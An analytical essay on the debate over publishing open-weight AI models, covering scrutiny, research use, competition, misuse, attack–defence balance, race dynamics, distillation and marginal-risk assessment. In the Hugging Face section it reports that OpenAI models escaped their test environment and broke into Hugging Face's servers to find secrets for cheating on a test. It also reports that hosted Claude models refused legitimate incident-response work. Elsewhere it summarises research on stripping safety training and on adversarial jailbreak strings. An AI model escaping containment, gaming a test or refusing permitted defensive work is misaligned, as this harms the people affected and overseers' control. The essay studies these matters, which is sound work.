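Twenty-five companies signed the letter at first, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Hugging Face. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), they were mostly chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security companies, and venture funds, and the few model developers among them already published weights. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had joined by then, but Anthropic had not.

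Many signatories would profit from more open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Tom's Hardware adds that, unlike Google and Amazon, companies running downloaded models on their own machines or with small cloud providers have no in-house chips to use instead of NVIDIA's. Cloud firms rent out computers whichever model their customers run, and software companies pay less for a model when its suppliers compete. OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, but the letter includes no request for any company to publish anything, so they gave up little by signing. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the letter contains no data and cites no studies, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

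The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers'. They do not say whether any model could be too dangerous to release with open weights.

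### Outside scrutiny

Broad release lets outsiders look for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. The developer's own testers have limited time and work for a company that wants to sell the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) gives examples of faults outsiders might find, such as a model repeating foreign propaganda or inserting hidden weaknesses into the code it writes.

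Much testing of AI models needs only a public API, through which anyone can send a hosted model thousands of questions and compare the answers. Access to the weights allows more thorough checks, because a tester can run the model without the host's filters and examine its internal calculations. The tester can also be sure of using the same version each time. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), a paper on public AI, notes that researchers often cannot verify which version of a hosted model they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way in ordinary use.

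Sceptics reply that researchers can have a model's weights without understanding them. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but they still learn most of what they know from its outputs. Landay adds that nobody can study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions without seeing the data. Researchers can therefore use an API to show that a model treats two groups of people differently, but they may need the training data and code to find out why.

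### Does the comparison with open-source software hold?

The signatories base much of their case on open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They say it showed that transparency can be safer than secrecy, and they expect the same to be true of AI.

The comparison with open-source software works well for reuse because, subject to the licence, anyone can copy a program or a set of weights, adapt it and build a business on it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites Linux and Android as open systems that support highly profitable products, but acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect.

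Faults are harder to repair in open-weight models than in open-source software. A programmer who finds a fault in open-source software can read the code, locate the faulty lines and send a correction to the maintainers, who can read it, test it and add it to the next version for everyone. If a model tends to write insecure code, the cause lies somewhere in billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read off which ones to change. An outsider can fine-tune a copy until it writes safer code, but the developer cannot tell what else has changed by reading the new numbers, and cannot easily combine several people's corrections into one model.

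Ye and Zhou (2026), in *From OSS to Open Source AI*, measured how much this matters. They compared 1.43 million software projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with 1.44 million models on Hugging Face. Among people who had changed the files of models published by organisations, 79.55% belonged to the organisation and another 19.36% worked for Hugging Face. Only 1.09% came from outside. An earlier study of company-owned open-source software found that outsiders had made 56.7% of the changes. (The first figure counts people and the second counts changes, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.)

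The two groups of users also wrote about different things. In software projects, 42.7% of messages reported bugs and 28.2% suggested improvements. For models, the largest share of messages, 40.0%, was about problems with using them. Ye and Zhou also found that software projects had, on average, more than a hundred times as much activity as models, though a few enormous projects inflate that figure. The median software project had 24 recorded changes, compared with 2 for the median model.

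Ye and Zhou interviewed ten developers, who gave further reasons for the gap. Outsiders usually lack the training data, and few can afford the computing power to test a serious improvement. One developer's company had invested more than $500 million in a year, 70% of it in computing. Publishing the data and code would let outsiders trace a fault to its source and propose a better training method, but someone would still have to pay to retrain the model.

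The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares open-weight models to proprietary desktop software, and only fully open models to open-source software. This slightly understates how adaptable open-weight models are, since users can change them far more than most desktop programs. But the comparison is more accurate than the letter about security, because publishing weights helps people find faults much more than it helps them repair the model together.

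### Research that needs the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) provides the best evidence of what researchers do with weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles reviewed highly cited papers that mentioned any of eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They found about 250 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, that used the models in ways that required the weights. They then examined 137 papers that used closed models and sorted the uses in both groups into eight kinds.

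| Use in research | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Continued training on large amounts of new text | Weights |
| Compressing a model so that it runs more cheaply | Weights |
| Combining models, or linking text with images | Weights |
| Modifying a model directly | Weights |
| Measuring how a model runs on different hardware | Weights |
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | Mostly weights; some APIs offer a limited version |
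| Examining a model's internal workings | Mostly weights; some APIs offer a limited version |
| Prompting, or studying outputs for chosen inputs | An API |

Researchers who had only closed models did almost nothing but prompt them, because an ordinary API returns a model's answer without the intermediate numbers behind it. A researcher with the weights can examine the model's internals by recording those numbers as it processes a sentence, changing some of them and seeing how the answer changes. Weights also let others repeat an experiment years later, whereas nobody can replicate a finding about a hosted model once its developer has retired it.

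The study cannot show how much research would disappear without open weights, because it selected papers that needed them. It also does not show that researchers need frontier weights. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one or a few accelerators, and 49 of the papers used GPT-2. Someone who opposes publishing the most capable models could accept every finding and say that researchers do well with older ones. Landay disagrees because some behaviour appears only at large scale, and he wants universities to build and study leading systems. They would need training data and code as well as weights.

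Developers could also offer researchers deeper access to hosted models. Miller and colleagues think developers have little reason to do this, because it could expose valuable secrets and threaten their revenue. For now, most of the uses in the table need downloadable weights.

### Control over data and continuity

If a model's weights are public, a hospital can run it on its own computers. Patient records then never leave the building, so the hospital doesn't have to trust a supplier's promise to protect them. AI Frontiers calls the privacy assurances of hosted services "parchment guarantees". The hospital can also keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes, whereas users of GPT-4o lost access to the model overnight.

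Some machines also need to run models locally. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, for which sending data to the cloud would be too slow and the connection could drop. This argument supports publishing small models more than large ones, because a drone could not carry the sixteen accelerators that Kimi K3 needs.

People who have a copy of a model can also adapt it. AI Frontiers reports that by August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 variants of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These figures show a lot of experimenting, but they don't measure how many variants people use.

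Most people would have to rent a large open-weight model from a host, which gives them a choice of hosts but not privacy. Landay wants users to be able to move their data and history between services, which would reduce lock-in even between closed models. If providers also guaranteed by contract to give long notice before withdrawing a model, an API would be enough for many customers, but those who cannot let their data leave their own systems, or cannot risk losing the model, would still need the weights.

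### Competition

Training a frontier model costs far more than most companies can spend. If its weights are public, a start-up can build a product on it without paying for the training, and several hosts can compete to run it. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups told the Trump administration in a letter that restricting access to foreign models could weaken them and create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

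The first hosts of Kimi K3 mostly matched Moonshot's price, so competition did not immediately make the model cheaper. But customers could switch to another host if one failed. Axios expects that widespread open models would make AI more of a commodity and reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The main weakness of this argument is that those profits also help pay for the next model. Volunteers can write software in their spare time, but they can't supply the data centres needed to train a frontier model. AI Frontiers acknowledges that only a few rich companies may be able to train such models, and that only companies with other income may be willing to give them away, "and even then perhaps only for a time". Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed fits that warning.

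Companies can compete to host a model only if they have its weights and a licence that lets them sell access. Moonshot's K3 licence requires larger rivals to get the company's agreement first. Companies can compete on products built with a model without meeting both conditions. Brookings argues that open weights let anyone build a "harness", the software that turns a model into a product such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Companies can also build harnesses on an API, as long as the developer doesn't cut off those that compete with its own products.

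### How Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best-known example of open weights helping a defender. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models when they escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Its staff had to work out what the models had done, which passwords and keys they had reached, and which actions were decoys.

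Hugging Face's incident responders first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

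Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The intruder had split up and encrypted many of its instructions, and GLM-5.2 helped staff decipher most of them, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face says that using AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company.

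Hugging Face's business depends on open models and it signed the July letter, so it had an interest in telling this story. But OpenAI confirmed that the investigation was already under way with open models when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face's conclusion was also modest. It advised defenders to choose and check, before an incident, a model they can run themselves, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

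A less open arrangement could have solved part of the problem. If Anthropic had already approved Hugging Face as a defender and relaxed the safeguards for it, Claude could have done the analysis. But Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company, which it could avoid only with access to a model's weights. The case also doesn't show that defenders need the most capable model to have open weights, since GLM-5.2 was good enough.

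A larger objection is that attackers can download the same model. The signatories assume that defenders will gain more from it, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it at least as likely that attackers will. One successful investigation cannot settle the disagreement, because it shows only what a defender gained from an open model.

### Dispersal of power

Even if competition keeps closed models cheap, a few companies might still decide who can use them. Landay worries that these companies also choose the values built into tools that shape how people work and think. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of firms. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open.

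Governments can use the same control. Landay cites the US Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take two Claude models offline in 2026. A government can shut down a hosted service by ordering one company to do so, but to withdraw a published model it would have to find every copy.

Published weights protect only people who can run them or find a host that will, and only their use of existing models. If the developer stops publishing, its users keep a model that falls further behind each month. Landay says that if "open" just means "downloadable", the world has "traded one set of closed labs for another". To become independent of today's developers, people would need the training data and code, and enough money and computing power to use them. Fair rules for admitting customers to a hosted service could limit a company's arbitrary decisions, but the company and its government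 could still switch the service off.

Removing a developer's ability to cut off law-abiding customers also removes its ability to cut off criminals. Whether people accept this depends on whether they fear a concentration of power more than misuse.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI argues that releasing models as public products while their abilities are still limited gives schools, employers and governments time to adjust to each one, and lets the company learn from how people use them. Altman traces this policy, called iterative deployment, to GPT-2.

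Users find faults that testing misses, partly because they have far more conversations with a model than testers do. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A team that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily, some of which users would report. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company had not tested specifically for this before the release, and it withdrew the update within days.

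This correction was possible because OpenAI hosted the model. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users adopt a fix. These developers also see much less of how people use their models. Iterative deployment is therefore an argument for public hosted access, not for publishing weights. A developer can learn about many faults from a large group of vetted testers, but society can adapt only to something the public can use.

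One objection is that users are harmed by the faults they discover. Another is that public use reveals nothing about models that are never released to the public. For example, the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The policy also works only if developers leave enough time between releases. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, quotes an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI earns money from each release and has competitors, so it has strong reasons to launch the next model before that research is finished.

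## What are the arguments for restricting access?

Most people who want developers to restrict AI models want them to restrict only some. Dario Amodei, the best-known critic of the July 2026 letter, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He and others worry about models that could help someone carry out a serious attack. They argue that a developer who publishes such a model cannot stop its misuse, that attackers may gain more from it than defenders, and that openness makes developers race each other and helps hostile governments catch up. Most of these are arguments against publishing weights or research, not against offering public products such as ChatGPT.

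### Misuse

The argument from misuse is that publishing the weights of a dangerous model will lead to more harm than hosting it. Some people will try to do serious harm with a capable model. A developer that hosts the model can detect and stop them, but it loses that ability once it publishes the weights, and users can then strip out the safeguards it trained into the model.

There is good evidence that users can remove the safeguards from openly released models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that users could disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Removing trained refusals takes a little more work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists several experiments on older models. In one, researchers undid the safety training of the largest Llama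 2 chat model for under $200 of computing power. In another, about a hundred training examples were enough to do this. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of a published model reveals little about altered copies, which nobody has to test before using them.

Someone who downloads a model also avoids the cost of training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while running a 750-word prompt cost at most six cents. An attacker may need only a few answers, for instance to find one critical flaw in a power grid's software. Kimi K3 is far larger, but running it for an afternoon costs a few hundred dollars at Hyperstack's price.

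Published weights can also help people attack closed models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to search for strings of characters that make a model obey a harmful request. With the weights, a computer can calculate how each change to the string affects the model's answer instead of guessing. The method also worked against the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hosted at the time.

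Opponents of restricting access reply that people misuse closed models too. Developers can see attempts in their own usage data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* (2026), and Toh and Jain cite a team that used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove its safeguards. That hosts stop only some misuse weakens the case for restriction but doesn't defeat it, because a host that catches even half of its abusers does better than a developer that has released its weights and can catch none. A host can also delete a harmful fine-tuned variant once it finds one.

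In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya accepts much of the security case for restricting access, but points out that keeping weights closed does very little to stop anyone who can steal a model or pay to train one. Restriction therefore protects mainly against attackers with modest resources, which is still useful because they far outnumber hostile governments.

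The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case for supporters of restriction. The models that carried it out were closed, and OpenAI itself was running them, with some safeguards deliberately reduced for a test. Mishcon de Reya says OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. The attack shows that closed weights alone don't make a model safe, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights would have been safer, since anyone who downloaded them could also have run the models with fewer safeguards.

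These arguments don't establish how much extra harm published weights cause. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that the harm should be compared with that from closed models and existing tools such as web search, which requires measurements.

### Attack and defence

A published model also helps defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face, so it matters whether attackers or defenders gain more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to compare these gains for any research that people might misuse. It argues that knowledge helps attackers more when they could not have found it themselves and when defenders have no good way to use it. If some AI models provide such knowledge, publishing them makes people less safe.

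Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have made the discovery anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Released weights help people who can run a model but could never afford to train one, a different group from the experts whom a research paper mainly helps.

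Publication helps defenders if it prompts more people to look for a solution, if a solution exists, and if that solution can reach everyone who needs it. The table compares four dangers that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss.

| Danger | Available defence | How the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often ready within weeks, that removes the flaw | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
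| A method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replacing the whole lock system | One building at a time |
| A faked voice of a company's chief executive on the telephone | Distrusting familiar voices, or screening calls | Changes in habits, or surveillance of private calls |
| A new virus | A vaccine, if one is possible (HIV still has none) | Vaccination of whole populations |

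Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Vaccinating people against a virus takes much longer than fixing software, which is unusually easy to defend. A programmer who learns of a flaw can fix the code, test it on a computer, and send the patch to millions of machines overnight at almost no cost per copy. Even when scientists know how to make a vaccine, they must test it on thousands of people and wait to see whether those people fall ill less often. Factories must then produce billions of doses, and health workers must give them, while the virus spreads. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of receiving the virus's genome in January 2020, but European and American regulators did not authorise any until that December, and vaccinating most of the world took at least another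 year. Amodei cites the American part of that effort, Operation Warp Speed, as a best case.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought publishing AI research was more like publishing details of a virus than of a software flaw, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits that can't be patched, such as recognising people by their voices. They concluded tentatively that publication would reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases". They considered only security, and accepted that other benefits might still justify publication. They were writing when the main worry was fake text and speech. Today's models can find and exploit software flaws, and their comparison suggests that publication helps defenders more with those flaws than with misuses that exploit social habits.

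Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave an example of this in a blog post of 16 August 2026. According to iXBT's *OpenAI призналась* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, he had an OpenAI tool examine his personal website. The tool found 13 security problems in 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. But Brockman controls that website and could change all of it at once. A hospital with old equipment may have to wait months to install a patch, if its supplier still makes one. Mishcon de Reya adds that defenders have to cover everything, while an attacker needs only one weakness.

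Brockman also wrote in his post that the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real cybersecurity abilities. He warned that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model due at the end of August from the developer of GLM-5.2, would make the threats considerably worse. In September he said that many models able to break into a company's systems might exist within six months, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He also wanted defenders to have such abilities so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code.

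A developer that can misjudge its own model this badly has good reason to avoid steps it can't reverse. The same admission also weakens the case for letting developers alone decide who gets access. iXBT reports that in late July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, and that it has not disclosed who now signs the final assessment.

Open models also help defenders, so restricting them does not necessarily make people safer from cyberattacks. The outcome depends on how fast attackers and defenders work, and open release may harm organisations that patch slowly even if it helps those that patch quickly. The argument that open models help defenders is much weaker in biology, because a defender with the same model as the attacker may design a vaccine sooner but must still test, manufacture and deliver it.

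### A closer race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), was concerned with AI far more capable than people. He used "openness" to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as possible. Developers who all have the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. A developer with a small lead would lose that lead by stopping to work on safety. Openness therefore makes it more likely that somebody builds very advanced AI without adequate controls.

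A developer's lead over its competitors matters most if some safety work can begin only when the system is almost complete. In Bostrom's example, this work takes six months, so a developer a year ahead could do it and still finish first, but one three months ahead would be overtaken. A lead also matters if making a system safe makes it less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a handicap that only a developer with a large lead could accept.

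Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will be careless. Suppose each frontier developer has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one does so is 41% with five developers and 88% with twenty.

Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. Openness makes it harder for one small group to take control of the future, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for being open. Outsiders can correct a developer's wishful thinking about safety. Bostrom thought people deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, which they can measure. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share the benefits whoever wins. He still tentatively judged that a closer race would, on balance, increase the risk of a catastrophe for humanity. But he thought that sharing safety techniques seemed "unambiguously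 good".

He suggested that a developer might avoid most of the danger by being open early and closing later, because early discoveries will have spread by the time they matter. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share. OpenAI's founders, for example, privately expected to share less over time.

One objection is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely even though they keep the weights of their best models secret. Secrecy therefore doesn't guarantee a comfortable lead, but developers can sometimes pause even in a close race. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. That is much shorter than Bostrom's six months, and no leading developer has tried a pause that long. Competitors can also agree to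 slow down together, and Exame reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for this.

These replies narrow Bostrom's argument. Openness is only one cause of the race, and closing models would not be enough to end it. Publishing weights may also tighten the race less than publishing research, because competitors who download a model don't necessarily learn how to train the next one. The argument is stronger against a release like DeepSeek's R1, which came with a paper on its training method.

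### Distillation and the spread of abilities

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secret, competitors can copy some of the model's capabilities by training their own models on its answers. This technique, called distillation, takes much less computing power than training from scratch, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

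| Company | Alleged exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and work with software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of software tools |

MiniMax accounted for most of the alleged activity. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for about 1%, though its requests were carefully chosen. Anthropic says that some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable for training a reasoning model. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use these grades to train its own model by rewarding the answers that score well.

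Anthropic says the companies reached Claude through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary traffic. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. Anthropic traced the activity through internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's alleged campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

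These are one company's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic describes its evidence in some detail but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the claims to Anthropic, and Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places them in a long debate over how to distinguish fraud from standard practice. Anthropic also claims that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't measure how much.

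The security argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that a foreign developer can then give the distilled model to its government or publish it. Anthropic predicts that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original safeguards, but it reports no test of the three companies' models. A developer that distils a model can add its own safeguards. Moonshot, for example, later left cybersecurity data out of the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it released.

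If the allegations are true, they also weaken part of the case for closed weights, because some of a model's abilities leak through the answers its developer sells to the public. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict hosted access as well. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational, research and start-up accounts, the types fraudsters used most, so genuine students and researchers now face more checks.

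The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's complaint about distillation hard to reconcile with the industry's own conduct, since AI companies have faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. It expects most legal disputes over distillation to depend on terms of service, which don't bind people who never agreed to them. These are fair objections to the claim that distillation is theft, but they don't address whether it spreads dangerous abilities.

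The most general objection to restricting access is that abilities spread whatever developers do. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 by September 2022, because of better chips and more efficient algorithms. Mishcon de Reya concludes that closed weights "may buy time" but do not change the long-term outcome. This argument rules out permanent secrecy, but Seger and colleagues claim only that developers should not publish some models "at least initially", until society can cope with them. Shevlane and Dafoe address a related excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

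The value of a delay depends on its length and on what people do with it. The Decoder cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by a few months. A few months is long enough to patch many software flaws but too short to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide. In biology, where defence is slowest, restriction would have to last much longer and cover every capable developer to make a large difference.

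### What Amodei proposes

Amodei published his July statement after reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would not reduce misuse, because the people who want to cause harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

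His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether the model is open doesn't affect this concern, and he thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for China's army and security services. His second concern is misuse of powerful models, and he thinks the risk may be higher with open weights.

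He supports three measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other ways around the rules.
- Governments should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests before release for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

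The chip controls follow from Bostrom's reasoning. If competitors can copy algorithms, who leads depends on computing power, and chips are much easier to control than ideas. Critics quoted by The Decoder reply that withholding American chips mainly encourages China to build its own industry. That could defeat the policy over a decade, but the policy could still be useful for a few years.

Amodei wants the tests to be global, including China, and to exempt less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. He thinks tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. Seger and colleagues want risk assessments to cover what users could do to a model after downloading it. Under such a test, a model might pass when hosted, because of its safeguards, but fail as a download.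 Amodei's position therefore rules out a ban on all open-weight models, but it could still stop a developer from releasing a particular model's weights.

### Do restrictions protect Anthropic's business?

Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to suppress competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic's absence from the July letter strengthened this suspicion, especially after Google and OpenAI signed. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning it wants rules so demanding that only large companies can follow them. He predicts long waits for approval while China moves ahead, and compares the proposed regulator to the DMV, the American state agency that licenses drivers and is notorious for its queues.

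Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. According to Kahn, Amodei noted that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Kahn thinks the charge of regulatory capture is overstated. He writes that large restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than small ones, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Mishcon de Reya thinks exemptions based on capability are the right approach, but doesn't want AI companies to set the thresholds alone.

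Exemptions for small companies answer only part of the criticism. Anthropic's most threatening open-weight competitors are developers such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost, according to Axios. A rule for highly capable models would still apply to these developers. Anthropic would therefore gain from strict limits on open weights whatever its motives, just as NVIDIA gains from their absence. Companies' public positions are not a reliable guide to what they lobby for. The Decoder says OpenAI reportedly continued to lobby against open weights after signing the letter in their favour.

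A claim about viruses or software can be true even if the person making it profits, so the charge of self-interest doesn't refute any of the arguments for restriction. It does give people reason to discount claims that only Anthropic can check, including its account of distillation, and to want independent testers. Restrictions can also concentrate power, even if nobody intends them to. Kahn reports that the British government is studying what would happen if the country lost access to the best American models, partly because the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

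### Alternatives to publishing weights

Seger and colleagues accept that open publication has done more good than harm so far. Their case for withholding some future models depends partly on finding safer ways to provide the same benefits. They consider three of these benefits: outside scrutiny, faster progress, and wider control over AI.

A developer can allow scrutiny while keeping the weights on its own servers by giving researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers get. It can support progress by collaborating with outside groups under secure conditions, or by using staged release. Seger and colleagues suggest spreading control by giving the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI. They also want developers and open-source groups to agree on which parts of a model are safe to publish, since a developer can release the weights, code and data separately. They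 expect that some companies would not do this voluntarily, and want governments to enforce it through licences, liability or fines where the risks are high.

Toh and Jain would give developers less say over access. They propose that public bodies sort AI systems into three tiers. Anyone could download simple models for learning. Researchers and businesses would have to identify themselves to use stronger ones, and only approved organisations could use frontier models, always through a hosted service or a controlled agreement. As written, the proposal would end the public's current access to frontier models through ChatGPT and Claude.

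The alternatives to open release work best for research and testing, where an outsider needs access for a limited time and purpose. They are much less useful to people who need a copy of a model that they control, though those people may not need the most capable model.

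## How much risk do published weights add?

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the extra harm attackers could do with them, beyond what they could already do with web search, ordinary hacking tools and hosted models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out how to estimate this risk. They reviewed seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models and found that six had not completed this analysis.

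Since then, researchers have tested how well safeguards survive publication and how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They know much less about the harm that follows a release.

### Six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues assess one danger at a time, in six steps. The table gives their answers, as of February 2024, for the use of AI models to find software flaws automatically.

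| Step | Question | Answer for finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or state agencies might search software for flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have free automated tools, and one flaw is enough for them |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of security, the same search tools, and rewards for people who report flaws |
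| Marginal risk | What evidence shows that open models make it worse? | No known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model |
| Ease of defence | How easily can defenders respond to the added risk? | Fairly easily, since models also help defenders, who know their own systems better |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions does the answer depend on? | Defenders will keep getting the best tools and will use them, and better models will not upset the balance |

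They concluded that open models added little risk here, but reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Users had already adapted open image generators to depict particular people, many of these generators could run on a phone, and victims had few defences. Even within cybersecurity, writing malicious software needs a separate assessment from finding flaws.

The added risk also depends on what the open model is compared with. A host can monitor how a closed model is used, but a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Closed models may therefore be less safe in practice than they seem, which would make the added risk of open ones smaller.

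Assessors also need to say which attackers they have in mind, because a model that offers nothing new to a government laboratory might still help an amateur a great deal. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that developers often leave this vague. It recommends that they specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they begin testing.

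The framework covers only dangers already identified, and it doesn't weigh them against the benefits of a release. Its estimates also go out of date. In 2024, the low risk estimate for software flaws relied on the lack of known successes and on the assumption that better models would not favour attackers. Today's models can carry out much of an attack by themselves, so both points need rechecking.

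### Do safeguards survive publication?

Developers used to judge the safety of an open-weight model mainly by how often the published version refused harmful requests, although users can remove the refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained private copies of the larger gpt-oss model to refuse almost nothing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

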